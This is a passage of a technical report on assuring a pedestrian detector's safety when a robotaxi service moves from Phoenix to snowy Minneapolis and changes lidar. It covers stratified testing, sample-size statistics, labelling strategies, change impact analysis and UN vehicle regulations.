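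| Subclaim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the relevant differences between the cities. | Climate records, crash reports, hazard analysis, pilot drives in winter | Ploughed snow blocks the pavements, so people walk in the road, and nobody listed this. |
| Test data cover every stratum. | The number of separate drives, storms and pedestrians in each stratum | All the heavy-snow frames come from one storm. |
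| The detector meets its requirement in every stratum. | The miss rate and its uncertainty in each stratum, at the confidence threshold used on the road | Annotators could not see some pedestrians through the snow, so the test never counted them as missed. |
| Every untested combination is justified or excluded. | Tests of the combinations most likely to interact, and a way to keep the vehicle out of the rest | An excluded condition begins while the vehicle is on the road. |
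| The vehicle detects departures from the tested conditions in time. | The monitor's detection rate and response time in conditions that its developers did not use | The monitor raises no alarm when the detector confidently reports an empty road. |

The existing data support little of this argument. Suppose the ODD has four kinds of precipitation (none, rain, light snow and heavy snow), two ground conditions (bare and snow-covered) and three levels of light (day, dusk and night). That makes 24 strata. Recordings from the two dry cities can fill at most the six with bare ground and either rain or no precipitation. The other 18 have no test data. The recordings in those six strata include no Minneapolis streets, so the developer also needs evidence that the change of city does not matter in those conditions.

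The objection that annotators miss pedestrians is easy to overlook because these misses make the results look better. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians pass in heavy snow, annotators see 900 of them in the images, and the detector finds 855 of those. The measured miss rate is 5%. If the detector also misses the 100 people the annotators could not see, the true miss rate is 14.5%. To check for this, the developer could ask people with position trackers to walk known routes in the snow.

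### From average precision to missed pedestrians

The third subclaim needs a requirement stated in terms of harm, which AP does not provide. Hawkins's example starts with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. It converts this into correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 m, and then into an mAP of at least 0.90.

Each conversion loses information. A detector that completely misses one sign in twenty can meet the 95% requirement, and so can one that misses each sign in a random 5% of its frames. If each sign appears in ten frames, the second detector completely misses only about one sign in 10 trillion. The mAP figure also averages over many confidence thresholds, while the vehicle uses only one.

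The proposed check on position has a logical gap too. Hawkins requires the detector to place signs within 1.2 m of their true position, and proposes showing that a box with too little overlap also breaks this limit. The safety argument needs the reverse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 m from its true position fails the overlap test. That isn't guaranteed, because a box can fit a sign perfectly in the image even if the system misjudges the distance.

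For the pedestrian detector, a more useful quantity is the expected number of missed hazards per million kilometres:

R = Σ kₛ cₛ mₛ bₛ.

For each stratum s, k is its share of the distance driven and c is the number of pedestrians per million kilometres for whom the vehicle must brake or steer. The detector fails to detect such a pedestrian in time with probability m, and b is the probability that no other safeguard then prevents a collision. The figures below are invented.

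| | Share of distance | Pedestrians per million km | Missed until too late | Other safeguards fail | Missed hazards per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare road | 80% | 2,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.16 |
| Snow | 20% | 2,000 | 2% | 50% | 4.00 |

The total is 4.16, compared with 0.2 if all the driving were on bare roads. Snow accounts for a fifth of the distance and 96% of the missed hazards.

Snow also increases the distance at which a detector must find pedestrians. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² stops in 21 m. If packed snow limits braking to 2 m/s², it needs 55 m, more than twice the distance. The detector's AP could be the same in both conditions even though it finds more pedestrians too late for the car to stop in snow.

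A drop of five AP points may hardly change the risk if it comes from loosely fitting boxes around pedestrians whom the detector still finds early, but it may multiply the risk if it comes from children whom the detector misses at 40 m. The developer should report the miss rate within the stopping distance for each stratum, and count a pedestrian as missed only if the detections across the whole sequence of frames leave the vehicle too little time to react.

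### Training data and test data

Training data are sufficient if the model trained on them meets its requirements, which a separate test can check. Synthetic snow, pseudo-labels and recordings from other cities are acceptable for training if they help. Test data have no such check before launch, so errors in them directly affect the safety claim.

Paterson and colleagues require separate verification data, which the model's developers must not collect or manage. However, their argument pattern has only one sufficiency claim, covering the development, internal test and verification data together. Separate claims would be clearer, because the datasets need different properties. Hawkins wants equal numbers of each sign in the development data but considers such balance undesirable in the verification data, where the team includes extra images of extreme and difficult conditions.

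Adaptation can support only the training claim. Suppose 100 pedestrians appear in unlabelled recordings from Minneapolis. A teacher model finds 80 of them, and the adapted detector finds 78 of those 80 and none of the others. Measured against the teacher's pseudo-labels, the detector's recall is 97.5%, but its true recall is 78%. Adaptation also creates a new model. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes the weights and makes earlier validation obsolete, so the Phoenix results for the old detector do not carry over to the adapted one.

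Synthetic data can mislead in a similar way. Hawkins adds artificial fog, rain and glare to the development data and also verifies the model on artificially altered images. The selected model maintains the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. Hawkins does not convert that level into visibility in metres, so a reader cannot tell which real fogs it represents. If training and testing use the same fog generator, a good result may show only that the model has learned to handle fog from that generator.

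Before synthetic snow could support the test claim, the developer would need to:

1. Record and label real snow in several strata, and generate synthetic versions of comparable scenes.
2. Check that the detector misses the same kinds of pedestrians at similar rates in both, because matching AP scores can hide different errors.
3. Use the synthetic data to predict the miss rate in a real stratum that played no part in building the generator.
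4. Add the error of such predictions to the uncertainty of every synthetic result.

Suppose the miss rate on synthetic data is 3%, but in the strata used for checking, the real rate was up to twice the synthetic rate. The developer should then allow for a rate of 6%, which would fail a 5% requirement. Synthetic snow data can reduce the need for real snow data but not eliminate it, because only real recordings can show how wrong the synthetic ones are.

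### Measuring, limiting, tolerating and monitoring

When observations contradict an assumption, Ullrich and colleagues recommend either narrowing the scope or changing the method. The developer in this example has four options and would probably combine them.

To measure the shift, the developer labels winter recordings from Minneapolis and calculates the miss rate in each stratum. This gives the most direct evidence, but the developer has to wait for winter. The next section covers how many recordings are needed.

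Limiting the ODD avoids some of that work. UL gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Its safety case must still cover snow that nobody forecast, by showing that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane and that snow is rare enough for the extra risk from these stops to be acceptable. That argument could work in Phoenix, but in Minneapolis snow is common and can lie on the ground for weeks after a storm, so excluding only falling snow would not be enough. A speed limit is a less drastic restriction. At 29 km/h the car in the earlier example stops within 21 m even on packed snow, so the detector needs no more range than on a dry road at 50 km/h.

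Redundancy can make individual errors tolerable if the sensors fail on different pedestrians. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 10% of pedestrians in snow. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 1% of the time. But snow affects both sensors, and a child behind a snowbank is hidden from both, so the true figure could be anywhere up to 10%. The developer has to measure joint misses in snow, because multiplying the separate rates would assume independence without evidence.

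Monitoring can restrict the vehicle once conditions change. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) combines observed conditions such as fog and light with uncertainty from the model and data to estimate how safely an object detector is working. This estimate is only as reliable as the evidence linking each condition to the detector's errors. A monitor built from the Phoenix recordings may flag snow as unfamiliar, but the recordings contain no data on how many pedestrians the detector misses in snow.

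### Deriving the ODD from data

Experts usually write the ODD early in development. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) argue that experts can often state the range of each condition but struggle to describe how conditions depend on one another, especially for weather. For example, an ODD that lists temperatures from −20 to 40 °C and rain as separate allowed conditions also allows rain at −20 °C.

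Their method derives the ODD from recorded conditions. Each recorded point xᵢ gives nearby conditions a value αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. For a single condition such as temperature,

αᵢ(x) = exp[−(x − xᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²],

where σᵢ sets how quickly it falls. The method combines the values from all recorded points into one affinity,

α(x) = 1 − ∏ (1 − αᵢ(x)),

and counts x as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose the developer recorded at 5, 10 and 15 °C, with σ = 3 °C. The affinity is 0.92 at 7 °C and 0.004 at −5 °C, so a threshold of 0.5 includes the first and excludes the second. If the developer also has examples that must lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the functions around nearby points until those examples fall well below the threshold.

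Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and an aviation case. The method gives the same result whatever the order of the recordings, which helps with certification. However, the ODD it produces describes where data exist rather than where the detector is safe. The number of visits to a condition does not affect the ODD's shape, so one snowy drive could add similar snowy conditions to it. The developer sets the threshold by limiting how often the method wrongly excludes conditions that belong in the ODD, but this does not limit how often it includes dangerous ones.

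Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance start from hazards. For an automated parking system, they trace a potential collision with a pedestrian back to conditions such as rain, sun angle and a snow-covered surface. They then use simulated drives to learn the boundaries within which the system is safe.

The published boundaries show why experts need to review such results. At 60 km/h in dry weather, the same conditions can satisfy both a rule that puts the car inside the ODD and one that puts it outside. In heavy rain at that speed, the rules allow driving only when the fog value is at most 2,615. If that value is visibility in metres, as in the study's list of attributes, the rules forbid driving when visibility is better than that.

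### Differences that nobody listed

Both methods can only use conditions that someone chose to record or analyse. If the developer records only temperature, speed and time of day, a street with bare pavements and one with blocked pavements can have the same values, and a data-derived ODD will not distinguish them. Stratified tests can miss the same difference, because they divide the data by the listed conditions.

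Part of the test set should therefore come from ordinary drives in the target city, on routes and dates chosen at random rather than to fill particular strata. These drives will include unlisted conditions about as often as the vehicle will meet them in service. They also allow a rough estimate of how incomplete the list is. Suppose engineers log 2,000 unusual situations during a winter of such drives, and 40 of them are of a kind seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate is then that about 40 / 2,000 = 2% of future unusual situations will be of a kind not yet on the list.

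This estimate assumes that future winters resemble the recorded one and that engineers recognise a new kind of situation when they see it. But a detector can respond to differences that people overlook, such as the flicker of LED street lamps. When the detector misses pedestrians and no listed condition explains why, engineers should look for the cause before treating the misses as random errors.

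## How much labelled data from the new domain is enough?

A few dozen labelled images from the new domain can be enough to train a model for it, but showing that the model rarely misses a pedestrian takes thousands of independent encounters, because a small test will usually contain no examples of a rare error even if the model is prone to it.

### Testing for rare misses

Suppose the developer in Minneapolis must show that the detector misses fewer than 0.1% of pedestrians until too late. Each pedestrian who passes the vehicle counts as one encounter, however many frames they appear in. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can claim a rate below p with 95% confidence once that chance is at most 5%, which requires

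n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995. A quick approximation is 3/p.

This test allows no misses, so detectors that meet the limit often fail it. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time. A test that permits one miss needs about 4,740 encounters, and one that permits two needs about 6,290. The developer has to choose the number of permitted misses in advance, because adding encounters after each miss until the result passes would raise the chance of a false pass above 5%.

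Four regions, four seasons and two rigs make 32 strata, which require about 96,000 encounters at 2,995 each. That is enough if the developer will launch only when every stratum passes, since a single bad stratum would block the launch at least 95% of the time. If the developer instead plans to open whichever strata pass, the risk of a false pass is higher: with all 32 miss rates exactly at the limit, at least one stratum would pass 81% of the time. For all 32 claims to hold jointly at 95% confidence, each needs a test at 99.84% confidence, which takes 6,459 encounters per stratum and about 207,000 in total.

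Even the smaller plan is unrealistic if it allows no misses. A detector with a miss rate of 0.01% would miss about ten pedestrians in 96,000 encounters, so it would almost certainly fail in at least one stratum.

The number of kilometres needed depends on which pedestrians are counted. Counting only those for whom the vehicle must brake or steer, at the invented rate used earlier of 2,000 per million kilometres, would take 1.5 million km for one stratum. Counting everyone who comes within stopping distance would take far less driving, but it assumes that the detector misses people on the pavement as often as people stepping into the road.

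### Fifty frames of one pedestrian

A camera may record 50 frames of the same person in a few seconds. If a dark coat against a dark wall hides the person in one frame, it probably hides them in the next. The design effect measures how much information this repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors in two frames of the same encounter. With 50 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 50 frames are worth 50 / 25.5, or about two independent ones. Five hundred frames would also be worth about two.

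Encounters on the same drive are correlated too. If each snowy drive includes 40 encounters with a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 2.95. The developer then needs roughly 8,800 encounters, from about 220 drives, instead of 2,995. The developer can't estimate this correlation from a test without misses and has to use more common errors, such as failures to detect people at longer range.

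Redundancy also affects training. In *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Waymo trained 3D detectors on up to 50 million examples. To avoid training on correlated frames, they took one randomly chosen moment, with three earlier frames, from each ten-second segment. Gains still slowed as the dataset grew. They attribute this partly to errors in automatically generated labels and partly to the redundancy of driving data, even across separate segments.

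### Borrowing from other strata

A hierarchical model can reduce the number of encounters each stratum needs by treating the strata as related. In its simplest form, the estimate for stratum s is a weighted average of the stratum's own miss rate yₛ and the overall rate ȳ:

estimate = wₛ yₛ + (1 − wₛ) ȳ, with wₛ = τ² / (τ² + vₛ).

Here vₛ is the sampling variance of the stratum's own rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across strata. The estimated rate for a stratum with little data therefore stays close to the overall rate.

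Suppose the overall miss rate is 2%, τ is 1 percentage point, and the detector misses 6 of 100 pedestrians in snow at night. The estimate from that stratum alone is 6%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The hierarchical estimate is 2.6%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, which is as precise as the stratum-only estimate would be with 6.6 times as many encounters.

The method assumes that, before seeing the results, the developer has no reason to expect any particular stratum to be worse than the others. That is false for snow at night. If the true rate there is 6%, pooling has hidden most of the problem. Adding terms for snow and darkness would help, but if the combination is unusually bad, the model would still pull its estimate towards what the separate effects predict. At miss rates near 0.1%, most strata will have no misses, so the data provide little information about τ and the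 answer depends heavily on what the developer assumed about it. Pooling is therefore more useful for deciding where to test next than for showing that the worst stratum is acceptable.

### Cities that nobody has tested

A developer needs encounters from Minneapolis to support a claim about how well the detector works there. Claiming that it will work in cities the developer has not visited requires encounters from a sample of cities. Even a million encounters from Phoenix would not be enough, because they all share one city's streets, signs and vehicles.

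If ten randomly chosen cities all pass, the same formula as before gives the largest share q of cities that could still fail:

(1 − q)¹⁰ = 0.05, so q = 26%.

Showing that fewer than 5% of cities would fail requires testing 59 randomly chosen cities with no failures. Each city needs its own test, so at 2,995 encounters per city the total is about 177,000 encounters. Wayve's tour of 90 cities would have shown that at most 3.3% of cities would fail if the company had chosen them at random and every one had met a stated pass mark, but it published no such result. Companies usually choose cities for commercial reasons or because they expect to do well there, and the calculation does not apply to cities chosen that way.

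Similarly, the sampling unit for a claim about future winters is a whole winter, and few developers will have recorded more than two or three in one city.

### More places or more hours?

Adding training data from new places improves performance in unfamiliar places more than adding hours of data from the same places. The best evidence comes from sidewalk robots, which are cheap enough for researchers to test many versions of a model. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) used recordings from 161 locations in 35 countries, made while people steered such robots remotely. They trained 21 versions of a camera-based navigation network, varying the number of locations and the hours from each, and tested them on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. No training data came from within 95 km of a test site.

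More hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and the benefit seemed to have run out by two hours per location. More locations did help. The share of route segments on which the robot failed followed a power law,

failure rate ∝ (number of locations)^(−0.229),

so doubling the number of locations cut failures by about 15%. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same kind of curve to estimate how much more data a driving system needs to reach a target.

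That is slow progress for a safety requirement. On this curve, halving the failure rate takes about 21 times as many locations, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 23,000 times as many. Extrapolating this far is speculative, but it suggests that diversity alone will not make a mediocre detector safe.

Local data also remained useful. Adding 25 hours of it from each test location increased the average distance to the first failure from 64 m to 123 m and reduced interventions from 0.86 to 0.67 per 100 m. Most of the local recordings included the test route itself, so this comparison favours local data. Success rates were close with and without local demonstrations, and Suomela and colleagues therefore conclude that diverse data can largely remove the need for them. The researchers acknowledge that four test sites are a small sample of the world's pavements.

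The evidence from cars is weaker. In Jaiswal's traffic-prediction experiment, training on 263,000 mixed scenarios instead of 63,000 did not lower the average surprise (0.236 with the larger set, 0.228 with the smaller), so more data from the same places seems to have added little there too.

### How few labels training needs

A segmentation model that starts from labelled source data can come close to its best performance with very few target labels. *TC-ADA* (Yan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) selected a small set of target images for people to label, then trained on these together with the labelled source images and the remaining unlabelled target images. The table compares its mIoU with that of UniMatchV2 for the move from Cityscapes to the bad-weather images of *ACDC*. UniMatchV2 used the same network and the same three kinds of data, but the target images to label were chosen at random.

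| Labelled target images | *TC-ADA* | UniMatchV2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77.7 | 72.7 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 73.9 |
| 100 | 78.1 | 74.3 |
| 200 | 78.5 | 75.5 |

A network trained on all 1,600 labelled target images, without Cityscapes, scored 77.7, so 25 labelled images did as well as 1,600. In four other domain shifts, training with 23 to 140 labelled images came within 1.9 points of the score with full labelling. This fits the earlier lidar result, in which ten labelled scenes closed most of a gap.

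The two methods differ in their training as well as their choice of images, so the 5-point advantage at 25 images is not all due to better selection. In a separate comparison with a smaller network, adding labelled source data raised UniMatchV2's score from 57.1 to 69.1 with 25 target labels.

*TC-ADA* reduces labelling but not recording, since it needs the whole pool of unlabelled images to choose from. The researchers also needed 406 more labelled images from *ACDC* to show that the 25 were enough. Those 406 are enough to measure an average score over all pixels, but far too few to show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand.

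### Choosing frames by expected information

A common way to choose training frames is to label those from which the model would learn most. Suppose a developer has several networks that fit the existing data equally well. The expected information from labelling image x is

I(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If one network gives a 90% probability of a pedestrian and another gives 10%, the average prediction is 50% and the expected information is 0.53 bits. If both give 50%, it is zero, because the networks agree that the image is ambiguous.

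The formula assumes that disagreement between the networks shows what they have yet to learn. If both networks confidently miss a pedestrian in a snow-covered coat, the expected information is close to zero and the frame will probably stay unlabelled. High-scoring frames also tend to be consecutive. *Bi3D* (2023), a method for lidar detectors, notes that neighbouring driving frames are so similar that choosing by uncertainty wastes labels on near-duplicates, so it favours frames that differ from one another. *TC-ADA* also favours variety, and gives extra weight to images in which an adapted model confidently finds rare classes.

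### Choosing places from street-view images

These methods choose among recordings the developer already has. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2026) instead used public street-level photographs to decide where to record, in *Efficient Cross-Country Data Acquisition Strategy for ADAS via Street-View Imagery*. They trained a traffic-sign detector on German data and adapted it to Poland, Sweden and France.

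Their better method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model lists the signs in each photograph and describes each sign by eight attributes, including shape, colours, symbol and language.
2. For each sign, a program finds the most similar German sign and counts the attributes that differ. A Polish warning sign that differs from its German counterpart only in its yellow background scores 1.
3. The scores of all the different signs at a location are added up.
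4. The locations with the highest totals come first on the recording route.

Because sending a car to each chosen place for every experiment would have been impractical, the researchers used existing recordings from the Zenseact Open Dataset. They matched more than 80% of these recordings with photographs taken within 10 m, then retrained the detector only on recordings from the chosen places.

In Poland, a quarter of the training data chosen this way gave an AP of 0.639 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.640 for all of it. That quarter also beat a random half, so the method needed about half as much data as random selection. With a quarter of the data in each country, the method beat random selection by 0.043 in Poland, 0.054 in Sweden and 0.076 in France. A simpler method, which selected photographs whose overall features differed from the German images, gained only 0.002 in Poland,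 and one of its highest-scoring photographs contained no traffic scene.

The saving is promising but uncertain. Adding up the scores favours places with many signs, so the chosen recordings may simply have contained more labelled signs than the random ones. Training on 75% of the Polish data also gave a higher AP (0.667) than training on all of it. Wu and colleagues attribute this to redundant and noisy data, but if it reflects variation between training runs, the gain of 0.043 in Poland is less impressive. The detector only had to separate signs from background, so the results do not show whether it could classify Polish signs by meaning.

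The study also measured the saving in training data, not in driving, and a real car would have to travel between the chosen places. The researchers estimate that searching photographs of all the roads in Poland, at one image per 20 m, would cost about $8,600. They allow 200 tokens per image, which looks low because their printed instructions to the model alone seem to be longer than that. Even at several times the estimate, the search would probably cost less than a long series of test drives.

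### When chosen frames bias a test

Images from places chosen for their unusual signs are good for training but misleading for testing. *Active Testing* (2021) observes that selection bias does far more harm in testing than in training. Suppose a developer has 10,000 frames with one pedestrian each. The detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in 1,000 difficult frames and 1% in the other 9,000, so the true miss rate is 1.9%. If the developer labels 500 frames of each kind and takes an unweighted average, the estimated miss rate is 5.5%. A sample with too many easy frames would underestimate the miss rate, which is more dangerous because the detector would seem safer than it is.

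Weighting corrects this if the developer chose frames at random with known probabilities. The standard estimator, which *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) calls the levelled unbiased risk estimator, is

Labelling only some of the images collected in the new domain can be enough to estimate a fixed model's average loss on all of them. If some images are more likely to be chosen for labelling than others, the plain average of their losses can be biased. A weighted average corrects for this, R = (1/M) Σ Vₘ ℓₘ, with Vₘ = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1]. Here N is the number of images collected, M is the number labelled, ℓₘ is the model's loss on the m-th image labelled, and qₘ is the probability with which that image was chosen from those still unlabelled. The estimate is unbiased as long as every unlabelled image has a nonzero chance of being chosen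 at each step.

N is the number of frames in the pool, M is the number to label, and qₘ is the probability with which the procedure picked the m-th frame from those remaining. The error ℓₘ is 1 if the detector missed the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. If every remaining frame is equally likely to be picked, all the weights are 1 and R is the plain average.

Every frame must have some chance of being labelled. If the developer always labels the 1,000 frames with the highest uncertainty, no weighting can recover the error rate on the rest.

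Weighted selection can also give less precise estimates than random selection. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) compared the two on image-classification tasks with up to 500 labels, and random selection gave the more accurate estimates. They think the model that guided the selection was poor at predicting where errors would occur. When such a model gives a frame a very low probability of being selected, and the frame is selected and turns out to contain an error, that error receives a very large weight.

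### Correcting machine-made labels

A developer can also have a second model label everything and pay people to check a sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two. Let y be 1 if the detector missed a pedestrian and 0 if it did not, and let f be the second model's verdict on the same encounter. With N encounters that only the model has checked and n that people have checked as well, the estimated miss rate is

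(average of f over the N) − (average of f − y over the n).

The second term measures how wrong the machine-made labels are and removes that error from the first. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √[σ²(f − y)/n + σ²(f)/N],

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets.

Suppose a slow offline model, which can also use later frames, labels 100,000 encounters, and its labels give a miss rate of 1.5%. People check another 1,000 encounters and find that the offline model overlooked misses in 0.5% of them and raised no false alarms. The corrected estimate is 2.0%, plus or minus 0.44 percentage points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 0.87 points, and it would take about 3,800 human labels to reach 0.44 without the offline model.

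The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, but in its basic form it requires the encounters that people check to be a random sample from the same conditions as the rest, so human labels from Phoenix cannot correct machine-made labels from Minneapolis. People also have to check randomly chosen stretches of driving rather than a list of detected pedestrians, because a pedestrian both models missed would not be on the list.

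Poor machine-made labels can make the interval wider than the human labels alone would. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by weighting the machine-made labels according to their quality. The weight λ ranges from 0, which leaves them out, to 1, which gives the formula above. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combined such a weight with selective sampling, and their estimates were usually more accurate than those from random or selective sampling alone. They tested this on tabular data and ordinary images, not on driving data.

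The saving largely disappears when the developer has to show that misses are very rare. If people check n encounters and find no misses that the second model overlooked, the rate of such misses could still be as high as 3/n. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the developer therefore still needs people to check at least 3,000 encounters in each stratum, however many the model has labelled.

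## What must be re-examined when sensors or region change after approval?

A developer cannot repeat every test each time a supplier stops making a sensor or the service adds a city. Engineers usually decide what to repeat through change impact analysis, in which they work out which claims and evidence a change invalidates, redo those, and keep the rest. They can usually keep less with a learned perception model than with conventional software.

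### Tracing a change through the argument

The analysis has five steps:

1. Describe the change in terms that matter to the model. "New roof lidar" is too vague. The description needs the beam spacing, range, scan pattern, mounting position and processing of echoes.
2. Trace the change to the assumptions, datasets, models and safety claims that depend on the old part.
3. Decide which evidence still holds, which needs checking and which no longer applies.
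4. Run the missing tests.
5. Update the assurance case, and record which vehicle and model version each result belongs to.

Software can help with the second and third steps. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method by Kokaly and colleagues that follows the links in a model of the system and marks each part of the assurance case for reuse, rechecking or revision. This method uses only the connections between the parts. Another requires people to inspect what the parts mean and discard false alarms, and a third, designed for machine-learning components, works with only one argument template.

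A missing link is more dangerous than a false alarm because an affected component may go unchecked. For example, the tracking software might ignore any object with fewer than five lidar points. If nobody recorded that an engineer chose this threshold for the old lidar, the analysis will not flag it, and with a sparser lidar the tracker will drop distant pedestrians that the detector found. Engineers can look for such cases by running recordings from the new sensor through the whole system and checking for unexpected changes in components that the analysis did not flag.

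### Why a learned model is hard to contain

In conventional engineering, a specification limits how much of a system a change affects. If a new brake sensor reports the same quantity with the same accuracy and delay, the software that reads it does not need to change, and most of the software's test results still apply.

A perception network has no comparable specification, because it learned what its inputs look like from the training data. Moving a camera by 20 cm changes every image, so every earlier test used inputs that the network will no longer receive. The change may be harmless, but the developer has to test the network to find out.

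Retraining on snow can also change what the detector does on a dry street, because the same weights process scenes from Phoenix and Minneapolis. As Ullrich and colleagues warned, earlier validation does not carry over to the new weights. A regression test checks whether a new version has become worse at something the old one did well, so an unchanged average is not enough to pass it.

Suppose the old and retrained detectors each miss 100 of the same 10,000 pedestrians in Phoenix, a miss rate of 1%. If only 60 of those misses are the same people, the retrained detector misses 40 people whom the old one found. Engineers should look at those 40, because a new weakness in detecting children between parked cars would matter even if the detector had improved elsewhere.

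Using the same pedestrians also makes the comparison more precise. If b people are newly missed and a similar number c are newly found among n, the standard error of the difference between the two miss rates is about

√(b + c) / n = √80 / 10,000 = 0.09 percentage points.

With two separate groups of 10,000 people it would be 0.14 points. After a change of lidar, however, the developer cannot make this comparison from the old recordings, which contain only the old lidar's measurements. The developer needs a car that carries both lidars, like the one Richter and colleagues drove through Europe.

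A developer can limit the effect of retraining by keeping the old model on the old vehicles. The evidence for those vehicles then remains valid, but the developer has to maintain two models and still test the new vehicles separately.

### A sparser lidar and a colder city

Suppose a robotaxi service is approved to operate in Phoenix with a roof lidar that spreads 64 beams over 25°. The supplier discontinues that lidar, and the replacement spreads 32 beams over 40°. In the same year, the company wants to expand to Minneapolis. It retrains the pedestrian detector on data from the new lidar and from both cities. The cameras stay where they are, and a separate camera-only network recognises traffic lights.

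The two changes affect the same safety margin. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier example needed 21 m to stop on a dry road and 55 m on packed snow. The table gives the approximate number of lidar points on a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide at those distances, assuming both lidars fire every 0.2° horizontally.

| | Dry road, 21 m | Packed snow, 55 m |
|---|---|---|
| Old lidar | 80 | 12 |
| New lidar | 25 | 4 |

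If the detector needs about ten points to find a person reliably, it can handle either change alone but not both. Falling snow would remove some of the remaining points. The vehicle could therefore pass a separate test for each change and still fail to stop for a pedestrian in its first winter.

The analysis might sort the evidence as follows.

| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-light recognition in Phoenix | Keep | The cameras and that network are unchanged, provided the new lidar does not block a camera's view. |
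| Survey of Phoenix roads, signs and traffic rules | Keep | Neither change affects it. |
| Pedestrian miss rates in Phoenix | Repeat as a regression test | Both the lidar and the detector's weights have changed. |
| Pedestrians missed by both camera and lidar | Repeat | The old figure depends on the old lidar's errors. |
| Detection and false-alarm rates of the runtime monitor | Repeat | The monitor learned what the old lidar's scans look like. |
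| Simulated drives with the tracker and planner | Repeat | Engineers tuned both to the old detector's errors. |
| Pedestrian miss rates in Minneapolis without snow | New | They show the effect of the city apart from the weather. |
| Pedestrian miss rates in snow with the new lidar | New | This is the test of both changes together. |
| Lidar performance in deep cold and with ice on its cover | New | Phoenix never produced these conditions. |
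| Stopping distances on snow and ice | New | They determine how early the detector must find people. |

The amount of testing depends on the number of strata. The earlier Minneapolis example had 24, none with data from the new lidar. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take 2,995 independent encounters in each stratum, or about 72,000 in total, and repeating the six Phoenix strata would add about 18,000. For a change of cameras, Bader and colleagues' rig distance could help decide which layout to test first, but it has no term for lidar beams.

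No customer will ride in a car with the old lidar in Minneapolis, so the safety claim does not need to cover that combination. Testing it is still useful for diagnosis, because if the new lidar fails in snow, results from the old one on the same drives show whether the sparser beams are responsible.

Making the changes one at a time would also help. The company could first introduce the new lidar in Phoenix, where it has old results for comparison, and then take it to Minneapolis. If the combined test fails, a speed limit may be enough for a limited launch. At the 29 km/h suggested earlier, the car stops on packed snow within 21 m, and at that distance the new lidar places about 25 points on a pedestrian.

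### What triggers a new approval, and who decides?

Standards leave the developer to make the first decision about what to re-examine. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), which covers hazards from faults in a vehicle's electronics, requires an impact analysis when a developer modifies an existing system or moves it unchanged into a new environment. UL 4600 calls for developers to keep the safety case consistent with the vehicle throughout its life, so a new sensor or region means re-examining the claims that depend on the old one. Neither standard gives a public authority the power to stop a launch unless a law refers to it.

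In countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. Under UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, the manufacturer must notify the authority that granted the approval of every modification to the vehicle type. The authority then decides whether to revise the documents, extend the approval (perhaps after further tests) or require a new approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, also has a section on modifications and extensions.

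UNECE's *Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to run a software update management system that checks, before each release, whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. A retrained detector can therefore need a new decision even if no hardware has changed. A later series of amendments may require manufacturers to change these management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025).

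A broader regulation for automated driving systems, number 185, is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved it in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Blocking it would require objections from more than a fifth of the participating countries.

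The new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Its treatment of changes is therefore especially important, and was still under discussion late in the drafting. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a December 2025 proposal by the engineering association SAE to clarify what a change in the area of operation requires of the safety case. Switzerland also asked whether a paragraph on authorities' powers applied to countries that accept another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval.

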